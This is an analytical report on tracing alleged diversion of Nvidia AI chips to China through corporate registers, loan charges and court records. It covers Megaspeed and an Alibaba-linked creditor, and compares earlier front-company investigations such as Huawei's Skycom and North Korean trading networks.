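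In recent years, Megaspeed's auditors gave unqualified opinions, the most favourable kind, meaning they thought the statements gave a fair picture of the company's finances. This is decent evidence that the assets and debts exist. But auditors do not normally establish who uses a server or whether its exporter had the right licence, so a company could get a clean audit even if its chips were being diverted. Liang found no published accounts for 2025, the year Megaspeed's largest known deals began.

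### The Speedmatrix charge

The best clue to the source of the money was in Malaysia. Under an agreement dated 18 June 2024, Speedmatrix pledged specified computing and network equipment, intellectual property and related rights to Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore), which Alibaba owns. Cheong and Liang (2026) found that the charge over these assets was still active on 11 November 2026, in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*.

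If Speedmatrix failed to meet its contractual obligations to Apex, the charge allowed Apex to claim the pledged equipment, generally ahead of unsecured creditors. Registering a charge lets other lenders see that the assets are already pledged. In Malaysia, an unregistered charge is generally void against a liquidator and other creditors, so Apex would have risked losing its protection by keeping the arrangement secret.

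This makes registered charges unusually useful evidence, because a creditor benefits from recording a charge accurately, while a hidden owner has reason to falsify a list of shareholders. The creditor can still be a front for someone else, and in this case Singapore's register suggests a link to Alibaba. It shows that Apex dates from July 2023 and has its registered address at Lazada One, a building that Alibaba and its shopping subsidiary Lazada lease.

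No shareholder list would have revealed the connection, because neither Apex nor Alibaba appears as an owner of Megaspeed. A search for charges on Megaspeed itself would not have found it either, since the Malaysian subsidiary made the pledge. An investigator would need several steps:

1. Buy Megaspeed's 2024 accounts in Singapore, which list seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets.
2. Look up each subsidiary in its own country's register, including its charges.
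3. Look up the creditor, Apex, in Singapore.
4. Find out who owns Apex and who uses its address.

The charge shows that Speedmatrix had obligations to an Alibaba company from June 2024 and put up equipment as security. The published details do not include an amount or show whether Apex was a lender, a customer or both.

### The short-seller's claim

Culper Research (2026) drew attention to the charge in May 2026, several months before the press did. Culper is an American short-seller, a firm that bets on a fall in a company's share price and then publishes research about that company. It alleged that Alibaba may have channelled billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's Nvidia chips. On this account, Apex passed much of the money to Megaspeed, which distributed it to its overseas subsidiaries.

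The charge confirms only a tie between Apex and one subsidiary, not the billions of dollars or the flow of money from Alibaba. Culper also relied partly on anonymous sources, including former employees and contractors, whom readers cannot check. It stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, which is a reason to look for independent confirmation. But a short-seller also has reason to get its facts right, since its next report will be trusted less if this one proves wrong.

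### What Megaspeed's internal records add

The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), a Reuters report, provided some confirmation in December 2026. It describes internal Megaspeed documents with 110 entries from 2024 and 2025. The entries total about $13.3 billion, but that includes deposits, amendments, loans and overlapping transactions, so it is much larger than Megaspeed's actual business.

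The documents repeatedly list Apex as a customer for computing services. In late 2024 it had monthly service agreements worth about $14 million to $16 million each. Two entries from March 2025 record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 computing modules and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Both amended an existing agreement that runs until March 2028.

These deposits come to about $3.45 million per system. In July 2025, Speedmatrix recorded an order for 249 Blackwell modules at $804 million, or $3.2 million each. Another $136 million for additional components brings the price to about $3.8 million each. If the systems are similar, Apex's deposits would cover roughly the whole cost of the hardware, and Apex would in effect be financing the purchase.

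Other figures suggest that Megaspeed bought particular machines with Apex in mind:

| Entry among the Apex deals | Speedmatrix order | Possible match |
|---|---|---|
| $445 million for 2,248 computing modules | $547 million for 2,248 servers with H200 chips | Same number of units |
| $1.1 billion for 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity | $804 million for 249 Blackwell modules | 249 × 180 = 44,820 |

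A petaflop here is a million billion calculations a second. A full rack of 72 Blackwell chips performs about 180 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, so the second match assumes that each module is a full rack. Either match could be a coincidence, but it is hard to believe that both are.

The internal records therefore make part of Culper's allegation more plausible. Billions of dollars from an Alibaba company may well have paid for Megaspeed's chips. The records also suggest a reason for the charge, since a customer that pays for servers before it gets any computing power would want a claim on the equipment. But the large deposits came nine months after the charge, and the report does not show that the charge secures them. The report also does not show where Apex got the money.

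Speedmatrix bought much of its equipment from Aivres Systems, a Californian company with ownership links to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the joint statement from the Commerce and Justice departments, but the Aivres order for 249 Blackwell modules dates from July. If Aivres filled it, Megaspeed got Nvidia's newest chips despite being on the list. Reuters could not establish which of the deals went ahead, who used all the equipment, or whether the sellers obtained any licences they needed.

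### The US listing of 23 November 2026

The Commerce Department announced that it was adding seven companies to the Entity List in a notice that it filed on 23 November. Bot Mutiny gives the names as they appear in the notice:

| Country in the notice | Company |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Megaspeed International Pte. Ltd. |
| Singapore | Swiftdata Pte. Ltd. |
| Singapore | Apex Enterprise Solutions (Singapore) Private Limited |
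| Malaysia | Speedmatrix Sdn Bhd |
| Malaysia | MSFusion Sdn. Bhd. |
| Malaysia | PT Megaspeed International |
| Thailand | Megaspeed (Thailand) Co., Ltd. |

Press reports differ on how many of these companies are Malaysian because of PT Megaspeed International. The notice lists it under Malaysia, but "PT" is the usual prefix of an Indonesian company. Malaysia's trade ministry counts only Speedmatrix and MSFusion as Malaysian, according to *Malaysia Tells Data Centres to Shun Seven US-Blacklisted Firms* (Faisal, 2026). An exporter that has the company recorded as Indonesian could miss it when screening customers by both name and country.

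The notice also lists "7Road International" as another name for both the Singapore and the Thai company. For Megaspeed, that name comes from the ownership record, and it will help banks and suppliers match old invoices.

The licence requirement for these seven companies covers everything subject to US export rules, not just chips. The rule on companies that listed parties own is still on hold, so for now the listing applies only to companies named in the notice. The notice does not name the American and Australian affiliates where Kang is the only officer.

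The stated reason for the listing is a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diverting advanced chips. The notice contains no claim that any diversion took place. A committee of officials from several departments made the decision, and it did not have to notify the companies or hear their side first. On the scale from recorded to proved, the listing is closest to an allegation, and a milder one than an indictment.

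Apex's inclusion suggests that US officials also took its connection with Speedmatrix seriously, although the notice does not mention the charge or name Apex's parent. Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would defend itself by all legal means.

Singapore police said in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed over suspected breaches of domestic law. This investigation was separate from the case of four people charged there with chip fraud. A year later, the Home Affairs Ministry denied a newspaper's report that Singapore had been investigating Huang Le over alleged links to Chinese intelligence, but said its investigations into Megaspeed were continuing.

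### Ownership, customers and the location of the chips

Nvidia has said that Megaspeed's owners and operations are all outside China and that it has no Chinese shareholders. Reporters' findings about the current legal owners agree with this. Swiftdata owns Megaspeed, and Bloomberg names Tan as Swiftdata's owner. Before November 2023, however, a company controlled by Huang Le, a Chinese citizen, held the shares, so Nvidia's statement would not have been true then.

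The filings do not establish that Tan is the beneficial owner. Nvidia's statement about shareholders and C4ADS's about beneficial owners could both be correct. A current business profile for each company would be a cheap next step and would show whether Tan is marked as a nominee, though the absence of a mark would prove little.

The evidence about customers is stronger. A public charge and the internal documents both connect Megaspeed to Apex, and the documents describe Apex as a customer. Bloomberg also reported that Megaspeed rented chips to Alibaba. But having a Chinese customer is not in itself evidence of diversion, because US rules still allowed companies to rent chips to Chinese firms for use outside China when Bloomberg published its findings in December 2025.

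The Bureau of Industry and Security changed that in November 2026 with its rule on rented computing power, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule also requires data centres and exporters to check their customers for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. An exporter would now ordinarily have to do the kind of search that led from Apex to Alibaba, but the known Apex deals date from 2024 and 2025, before the rule.

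The filings provide the weakest evidence on where the chips are. The customs data show chips arriving in Malaysia and Indonesia. The charge covers equipment that Speedmatrix pledged, but the published details do not include its location, and equipment can move while a charge stays on the register. The internal documents also include an odd $42 million deal in which the Singapore company agreed to buy 166 H800 units. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, and the US restricted it in 2023. The deal could have involved leftover stock that somebody had to sell elsewhere, so it is a lead at most.

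Megaspeed and Nvidia cite inspections to rebut the claims that chips were diverted. The Times of India quotes a Megaspeed statement from December 2025 that US and Malaysian officials and Nvidia had made several visits over six months and found "no evidence of any violations". Nvidia told Bloomberg that it had accounted for all the chips at the sites, and in November 2026 it described the diversion claims as "thoroughly investigated and debunked". The Commerce and Justice departments confirm that Commerce agents made an on-site check in June 2025. But the criminal investigation continued afterwards, so US officials evidently did not think the check had settled the matter.

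Bloomberg found no clear proof of illegal transfers either, but it did find that the number of imported chips did not match the data centres it could identify. The internal documents allow a rough version of the same comparison. Each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server's power, so 136,000 chips would need around 200 megawatts. One Malaysian agreement from May 2025 covers 96 megawatts, enough for fewer than half of them. A proposed deal for another 100 megawatts was for delivery in 2026. Megaspeed also had leases with at least three other data-centre companies, whose capacity Reuters does not give, so the gap may not be real.

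Even a perfect count would be accurate only on the day of the inspection. One of those landlords, Bridge Data Centres, has since removed Megaspeed as a tenant, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Any servers there would have had to be moved, and no company register would record the move.

Megaspeed said on 12 November 2026 that it had hired a US law firm to make a full inventory of its chips and review its compliance with export controls. An inventory with serial numbers and locations would give officials a record of where the chips are, which the filings do not, and they could compare it with the suppliers' invoices. Because the firm works for Megaspeed, someone independent would still have to visit the data centres and check the list.

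## Investigations of whole networks, from Huawei and Skycom to AI chip buyers

Megaspeed attracted attention because it bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, but most investigations of whole networks start with something much smaller, such as a sales proposal, a seized ship or an unfamiliar exporter in a customs record. Investigators then use company registers to find who is behind the first firm and what else those people own. This method is older than the chip controls, and the older cases are useful because some have already led to charges, admissions or official findings.

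### Skycom's filings in Hong Kong

In December 2012, Reuters reported that Skycom Tech, a Hong Kong company with an office in Tehran, had offered Iran's largest mobile phone operator at least €1.3 million worth of Hewlett-Packard computer equipment, despite US sanctions. At least thirteen pages of the proposal carried the words "Huawei confidential" and the logo of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. Huawei called Skycom a local partner and said neither company had supplied the equipment.

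The proposal alone was weak evidence, because distributors often reuse their suppliers' documents. Reuters then went through Skycom's filings at Hong Kong's Companies Registry and reported in January 2013 that Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer and the founder's daughter, had been a Skycom director from February 2008 to April 2009. Several other directors also seemed to have Huawei connections.

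The filings also covered Skycom's shares. According to Gizmodo, a Huawei subsidiary sold Skycom in 2007 to Canicula Holdings, a shell company in Mauritius. Reuters reported in the Taipei Times (2019) that the transfer took place in November 2007 and that Canicula, set up in 2006, kept the shares for about a decade.

Meng joined Skycom's board three months after Huawei had sold the company, and that timing is more revealing than either fact alone. It could be innocent, since a seller may keep a board seat until the buyer has paid. US prosecutors later recounted Huawei's explanation that its shares and Meng's seat had helped it manage a business partner. But according to the filings, Huawei no longer had any shares when Meng took the seat.

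Court documents in the later US case allege that Huawei told a bank it had sold its Skycom stake in 2009, the year Meng left the board. The Hong Kong filings date the sale about two years earlier, and the bank could have bought copies for a few dollars.

Reuters later described the links it had found as "deep", as quoted in *Skycom Tech Co Ltd*, a profile of the company by the advocacy group UANI. The links in the filings were a former shareholding and some shared directors. These suggested that Huawei still controlled Skycom, but that inference depended on who owned Canicula, which the filings did not show.

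### From a shared director to control

Canadian officials arrested Meng on 1 December 2018 at the United States' request. A Canadian affidavit alleged that Skycom was a front for financial transactions with Iran, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. The US indictment called Skycom an "unofficial subsidiary" of Huawei, according to *Huawei hid business operation in Iran after Reuters reported links to CFO*, a June 2020 Reuters report published by Iran International. Huawei and Meng denied the charges.

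Prosecutors also supplied information missing from the Hong Kong filings. They alleged that Meng told a bank executive in about August 2013 that Huawei had sold its Skycom shares, without disclosing that Huawei also controlled the buyer. The bank had been asking questions because of Reuters' articles, so the register search helped bring about the meeting that became central to the case against Meng.

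After the arrest, Reuters looked for Skycom in other countries' records. In the Middle East, it found that a senior Huawei executive had been Skycom's manager in Iran and that at least three people with Chinese names could sign for both companies' bank accounts, according to TechNode's summary, *New documents link Huawei to suspected front companies in Iran, Syria* (2019). *Top Huawei executives had close ties to company* (Stecklow and Rochabrun, 2020) reports further links between the two companies in Brazil. Class FM's repost of the article, *Top Huawei executives closes ties to company*, traces these links to corporate records in the state of São Paulo.

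The bank signatures are the strongest part of this evidence because someone who can sign for an account can move the company's money, while a director may only attend meetings. Two firms could share one signatory because they use the same accountant, but three shared signatories and a Huawei manager are hard to explain if Skycom was an independent local partner. Internal Huawei documents that Reuters obtained in 2020 were further evidence that Huawei controlled Skycom.

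In September 2021, Meng reached an agreement with US prosecutors that suspended the charges against her, and the prosecutors dropped the charges the following year. She accepted a statement of facts according to which Huawei controlled both Skycom and Canicula. This is stronger evidence than an allegation because Meng was in a position to know. But no court tested the statement, and Meng accepted it for herself, not for Huawei. She also had a strong reason to sign, because the agreement let her go home after almost three years on bail in Canada.

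Reuters' 2013 inference was therefore very probably right, but reaching that conclusion took more than eight years and a great deal of evidence from outside the registers. Skycom had dissolved in 2017.

### North Korea's partners in Liaoning

This method suits North Korea's trade because so much of it goes through companies registered elsewhere. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, cites a 2014 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute of 161 entities involved in illicit North Korean activity. About 74% had registered through third countries or individuals. Yet 91% of the targets on the US sanctions list for North Korea, and 84% of those on the United Nations list, were inside North Korea.

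C4ADS's *In China's Shadow* (2016), a joint study with the Asan Institute, looked for the missing companies abroad. The researchers first collected ships, companies and people that earlier cases had linked to North Korea. They studied how the front companies among these were set up, including their use of nominee services, and then followed one network in detail through Chinese ownership and director records.

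That search led to Ma Xiaohong, a businesswoman from the border city of Dandong, and her Liaoning Hongxiang Group. C4ADS used company registers to link the group's companies, and Zhou Jianshu, a manager in the group, was one of the people who connected them. Trade data showed that the group had done more than $500 million of business with North Korea in about five years. To find out what the companies were doing, C4ADS also used shipping records and online classified advertisements for materials with possible military uses.

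Police in Liaoning province announced an investigation of Ma's main trading company on 15 September 2016, four days before C4ADS published. On 26 September, the US Justice Department unsealed charges against the company, Ma, Zhou and two colleagues. Prosecutors alleged that they had used 22 front companies, in places such as Hong Kong, the British Virgin Islands and the Seychelles, to move dollars for a sanctioned North Korean bank. The Treasury put all five on its sanctions list the same day.

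The study and the prosecutors' investigation probably ran in parallel, rather than the study leading to the charges. The Chinese police acted before the study came out, and prosecutors could hardly have built a case about 22 companies and their bank accounts in a week. The overlap is therefore more valuable as a check, since prosecutors named two of the same people and had access to bank records that C4ADS lacked. The specific charges are still allegations, because none of the four has stood trial in the United States.

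Exposing the network may not have changed the trade much. CCAS's *CHINA-NORTH KOREA*, a news digest, reports that official trade between the two countries was about $5.5 billion in 2015. Liaoning Hongxiang's roughly $100 million a year would be about 2% of that. The digest also quotes Choe Kyong-hee, a North Korean defector at Hanyang University, who expected illicit trade to continue despite the crackdown.

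A later investigation of the ship *Jie Shun* worked the other way, from seized goods to company registers. Egypt stopped the ship near the Suez Canal in 2016, and a UN panel reported that it was carrying about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under iron ore. Egyptian authorities determined that Hua Heng Shipping owned the ship. The Royal United Services Institute in London (RUSI, 2021) found that Hua Heng was one of several Hong Kong companies registered in the name of Li Anshan, the chief captain of a Chinese shipping firm. Those companies also linked Li to other North Korean vessels and a sanctioned North Korean shipping company.

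Inspectors had already found the weapons aboard the *Jie Shun*, so nobody had to infer from Li's companies that they were there. The need for such inferences is the usual weakness of a register search. Investigators needed the registers only to work out who else was involved, which is the best use of them.

### Hong Kong traders and Russian customs records

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led to a much larger set of Hong Kong suppliers. Researchers studying them had a great advantage over anyone tracing AI chips to China because they had access to detailed Russian customs records. These records often name the foreign seller, the Russian buyer, the product and its price.

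In July 2024, The New York Times reported in *The Illicit Flow of Technology to Russia Goes Through This Hong Kong Address* that at least four companies operating from an office building at 135 Bonham Strand had sent millions of restricted chips and sensors to Russia, some of them to military suppliers. Nearly $4 billion worth of restricted chips had reached Russia since the invasion of Ukraine, from more than 6,000 companies. *Beneath the Harbor* (2024), published the same month by an advocacy group, the Committee for Freedom in Hong Kong Foundation, counted about $2 billion of goods shipped from Hong Kong to Russia between August and December 2023. About $750 million of those goods were on the list of items that Western governments most want to keep from Russia's military.

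The reporters started with customs records of restricted goods, then found in company registers that several of the sellers had used the same building. Starting with the building would have given them a list of small companies, most of them probably harmless, so the shared address is less important to this evidence than the headline suggests. Someone who closed one company and opened another next door could look like a new supplier in the customs data, but a repeated address or director would reveal the connection.

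This trade is hard to stop one company at a time. The $4 billion is divided among 6,000 companies, an average of less than $700,000 each, and forming a new Hong Kong company costs a tiny fraction of that.

China has no comparable public customs data that name both parties, which makes AI chips harder to trace. But a few server racks are worth more than an average Russian supplier's entire trade, so lenders, manufacturers and landlords may keep records of them.

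### Two licensed companies with empty offices

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reported that the two companies, New Matrix and Maginfra, had empty offices and ties to sanctioned military suppliers. The story came from a New York Times investigation by Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), which The Business Times (2026) reprinted as *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms*.

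This investigation started with companies the US government had already approved. Late in 2025, President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, but the Commerce Department had to review the companies involved for national security risks. It cleared New Matrix to assemble the chips into AI servers. Times reporters went to the company's listed address, in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing, and found an unfinished room with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building's directory did not include New Matrix, and two employees at the property management office had no record of it.

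New Matrix was 17 months old, so it was formed in about June 2025, roughly half a year before the president's decision. It was therefore probably not formed just to apply for the new H200 licences. But, like Swiftdata, it would fail the US check for customers formed after October 2022.

The key documents are Chinese corporate records. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, the private equity firm Wise Road and its founder, Li Bin, have links to other companies whose records also name two of New Matrix's main owners. The US Commerce Department put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the New York Times that New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

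That evidence is suggestive, but its strength depends largely on the two owners' roles in those records. The link would be serious if they are directors of a Wise Road company, but weak if they once held a small stake in a company that Wise Road also invested in, since private equity firms invest alongside many people. If the owners are individuals, investigators also need to rule out namesakes, because the Chinese register doesn't include identity numbers.

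The case against Maginfra rests on a link that analysts draw to Inspur, the server maker that the US blacklisted in 2023. The Times also reported in September that Maginfra's office appeared unused. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a Hungarian summary, the two companies share patents and staff. Patents supplement a company register well because they name inventors and applicants, and can show people working together when no shares have changed hands. Shared patents can also come from an ordinary joint project or an engineer who changed jobs. Dates would help to separate these explanations, because an engineer who filed patents for both companies in the same month would be better evidence than one who left Inspur in 2022.

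Other outlets stated some of these claims more strongly when they repeated them. The Times connects New Matrix's owners to Wise Road and its founder, but HardverFokusz.hu calls Li Bin the founder of New Matrix. The Tom's Hardware headline says the companies were "cleared to buy" banned chips, although they had licences and New Matrix was approved to assemble servers. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026), a news digest, reports that both companies were to assemble servers for other customers, so the chips would end up with those customers.

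Better ownership records would also be of limited use because New Matrix assembles servers for others. Even if Wise Road secretly owned all of New Matrix, the recipient's name would be in a sales contract or a licence application. And if New Matrix were completely independent, its customer could still be a military laboratory. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, told the Times she doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing enough to make sure companies followed the terms of their licences.

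Li Bin also chairs Tsinghua Unigroup, according to AiSeek. A subsidiary of that conglomerate won the contract for four A100 chips in C4ADS's fact sheet. New Matrix and the contract would be only a few steps apart on a graph, but Tsinghua Unigroup is a large group in the Chinese chip industry, and many technology firms must be within a few steps of it. The connection is a reason to reread the contract, but it adds almost nothing to the case that New Matrix is a front.

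Passing the government's review is some evidence in the companies' favour, because officials may have seen ownership papers and contracts that reporters could not, but its strength depends on how carefully officials looked. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it reviews every application for national security risks. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the bureau had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

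New Matrix and Maginfra remain suspects because of an empty office and an inferred connection. Nobody has shown that either company received a chip and passed it to a forbidden user. Nvidia says China strictly limits H200 imports, so the companies may have handled very few.

Inspur's case also shows that a blacklisted group may not need a hidden company. Its American subsidiary, Aivres, exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, according to a Times investigation relayed by Asia Times. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, and Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba ultimately used the servers. Aivres was not on the Entity List, even though its connection with Inspur was known.

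### Chinese filings that mention the hardware

Two other reports from November 2026 used Chinese records that concern the servers themselves. These are rarer than ownership records, and more useful.

Bloomberg reported that Aperia Cloud Services, a Singapore partner of Nvidia, had bought Dell servers with H800 chips, and that Chinese government filings later linked the servers to an AI firm in Shanghai. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner's Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026), a person familiar with the purchase also provided information, but Bloomberg did not say how the equipment was acquired. The evidence does not show how or when the servers got from Singapore to Shanghai. The date matters because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023.

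The second case concerns a single rack. Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reported that a firm called Shuoyao had pledged the equipment as collateral for a $14 million loan. Shuoyao says its ties with Megaspeed are limited to "ordinary commercial cooperation".

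A pledge like this has the same advantage as the Speedmatrix charge in Malaysia, because the lender wants an accurate description of the asset. It also locates the hardware in China, which the Malaysian charge did not. But a loan of $14 million would be oddly large, at around four times the price of one Blackwell rack, which Megaspeed's internal records put at $3 million to $4 million. Shuoyao may have pledged other assets, or smuggled racks may sell for far more in Shanghai than in Malaysia.

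Bloomberg traced the rack, a GB300 NVL72, to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Three days after the first reports, Gigabyte said the rack was a licensed sample that had gone to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How it got from there to China is unconfirmed. If Gigabyte is right about the licence, the rack's presence in a country other than the one declared is good evidence of diversion. Neither that evidence nor Huang's link to the building establishes who moved the rack.

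### Confirmed findings and open suspicions

The investigations differ most in what happened after publication.

| Investigation | Starting clue | Registers or filings | Companies linked | Decisive document | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skycom | Sales proposal in Iran | Hong Kong; later Iran and Brazil | Skycom and Canicula, to Huawei | Director and share-transfer filings | Meng accepted in 2021 that Huawei controlled both; Huawei denied the charges |
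| Liaoning Hongxiang | Known North Korean ships and companies | Mainland China and others | 22 alleged fronts, by prosecutors' count | Ownership and director records, with trade data | US charges and sanctions; no US trial |
| *Jie Shun* | Ship seized by Egypt | Hong Kong | Several in Li Anshan's name | Filings for Hua Heng Shipping | Egypt named Hua Heng as the owner |
| 135 Bonham Strand | Russian customs records | Hong Kong | At least 4 | Customs records | Shipments documented; the sellers' knowledge less clear |
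| New Matrix | US approval for H200 chips | Mainland China | New Matrix, to Wise Road's circle | Shareholder records | Suspicion |
| Maginfra | US approval for H200 chips | Patent and staff records | Maginfra, to Inspur | Shared patents | Suspicion |
| Shanghai rack | Blackwell hardware in a data centre | Loan pledge | Shuoyao, to a site linked to Huang | Description of the pledged rack | Gigabyte confirmed the rack's origin; route unknown |

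In all three cases, important confirmation came from a source outside the registers with direct knowledge. For Skycom it was a company executive, for the *Jie Shun* a government that had seized the ship, and for the Shanghai rack the manufacturer. Another shared director or address would not have provided the same confirmation.

This table can't give a meaningful success rate. Counting three confirmed cases out of seven gives 43%, but that treats New Matrix as a failure only a month after the article, although confirmation took more than eight years for Skycom. Leaving out the four unresolved cases gives 100%, but so would almost any set of cases, because an event that counts as a refutation hardly ever occurs.

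The choice of cases is just as much of a problem. People still discuss Skycom because Canada arrested Meng. Without the arrest, Reuters' 2013 article would probably be one of many half-forgotten stories about a director's past connections. Suppose one newsroom examines six networks and another sixty, and each publishes three findings that later prove correct. Their published records would look identical, but half of the first newsroom's leads were right, compared with one in twenty of the second's.

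The H200 approvals are unusual because the starting list of companies is roughly known. People familiar with the decisions told the Times that Commerce had cleared about two dozen Chinese companies, among them Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai business. The Times raised concerns about at least four: New Matrix, Maginfra, and Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, which both have ownership ties to military suppliers. That rate, about one in six, is how often reporters found something worrying. Whether they were right depends on who received the servers, which Commerce could check for all two dozen companies, including those the Times did not flag.

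## Court cases: what the registers would have shown

Reporters rarely learn whether a company they suspected really was a front. Prosecutors are more likely to find out, so their cases allow a rough test of register searches. An investigator can take a company that prosecutors call a front and work out what a careful supplier could have learned from its filings before the sale.

The results are provisional because most of the cases are still allegations. The known guilty pleas in the American cases are those of Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, his company Hao Global, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker in the Supermicro case. Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* also mentions judgments and a ruling that excluded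 key evidence, but does not identify the cases. No known plea or verdict has established the guilt of the other people named here.

Many of the buyers were American companies, and each US state keeps its own company register. The Florida, California and Texas registers are free or cheap to search. They normally give a company's formation date, its address and the people who manage it, but not its shareholders. Private companies in these states don't publish accounts.

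### Fronts that belong to the accused

Janford Realtor LLC of Tampa, Florida, bought Nvidia chips. Despite its name, it never took part in a property deal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford and used it as a front with Jing Chen and Brian Raymond, whose electronics company in Alabama supplied chips. The four allegedly sent 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025. Officers stopped two more exports, one of ten supercomputers with H100 chips and one of 50 H200s.

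A seller could notice without a register that an estate agency was ordering AI chips, and a search in Florida would probably also have found Ho or Li. But Janford's alleged supplier was Raymond, who was allegedly part of the scheme and had no reason to search. An honest distributor that looked up Raymond's business would have found an electronics company buying electronics. Fortune (2025) reports that the group also placed orders through a second American company, which the indictment does not name. Janford's name was the strangest of any buyer in these cases, but a seller who would have questioned it may never have seen it.

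ALX Solutions, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang's company in El Monte, California, would have failed the check on formation dates. It was formed in 2022, shortly after the chip controls began, according to Freifeld's report on the criminal complaint. The alleged exports began in October 2022, so if both dates are right, the company was exporting within weeks of its formation. But the US government did not recommend this check until 2025, near the end of the alleged scheme.

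Searches on ALX's supposed customers were more revealing. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*, investigators reviewed export records, business records and company websites and found that at least 21 shipments had gone to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Anyone with the export records could have noticed that these were odd final destinations for AI chips, since freight forwarders move other people's goods. It was harder to see that none of the supposed customers had paid ALX and that its payments had come from companies in Hong Kong and China, including one that sent $1 million in January 2024. Officers later found messages on the defendants' phones about using Malaysia to get controlled chips to China.

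The Justice Department's releases on the other American companies discussed below leave out formation dates, and the release on ALX probably includes one because it looks bad. If prosecutors mention a company's age mainly when it is suspicious, their releases can't show how often fronts are new.

Hao Global, in Missouri City, Texas, is the best-established example of a front because it and Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports in October 2025 (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Hsu bought chips from a supplier in North Carolina and shipped them as "adapter modules" and "computer servers" (Dennis, 2026, *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*). The case is part of the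 Operation Gatekeeper investigation.

The US attorney described Hao Global as a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", as quoted by KEDT (2025). A Texas filing would not have shown this, but a supplier could have noticed that a little-known company was spending an extraordinary amount of money and asked where the money came from. More than $50 million had come by wire from China, some of it from a logistics company in Hong Kong.

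These three companies illustrate a type of front that is hard to catch because a search for its controller finds the right person. The register probably names Ho, Geng or Hsu, and there may be no other owner behind them. A check for a Chinese parent company also finds nothing. The connection with China is a customer, who appears in payments and messages but has no reason to appear in a company filing.

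### Established businesses and insiders

An established operating business lacks even the weak warning signs of a new front, because it has a trading history, staff and a reason to buy servers. Its filings can all be accurate even if it lies about who will use the servers.

Earthmade Computer, a Californian reseller, may be an example. Prosecutors announced charges against its owner and chief executive, Greg Lui, in October 2026. Dennis reports that the alleged scheme sent servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and on to China, and that it was worth $300 million and involved $176 million in wire payments. Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, adds that some of the goods went through Singapore and that prosecutors allege false paperwork. Buying computers is normal for a computer company, so the purchases would not have looked out of place, and an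 ownership search that led to Lui would have identified the person now accused, with no one else behind him.

The route also helped to avoid attention. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in a Los Angeles case said shipments to Malaysia and Singapore did not require licences at the time, so the papers looked valid when the goods left the United States. The licence rule of November 2026 covers both countries but exempts buyers with headquarters in the United States, so an American front might still be useful to a smuggler.

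In the Supermicro case, the buyer allegedly had help from inside the manufacturer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* calls the buyer "Company-1" and places it in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors accuse Sun, the Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw, and Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office. The alleged scheme worked as follows:

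1. Liaw and Chang told executives at Company-1 which servers to order.
2. The defendants and those executives prepared false records that named Company-1 as the end user, so that Supermicro would approve the sales.
3. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1.
4. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

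Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, allegedly reached China between late April and mid-May 2025.

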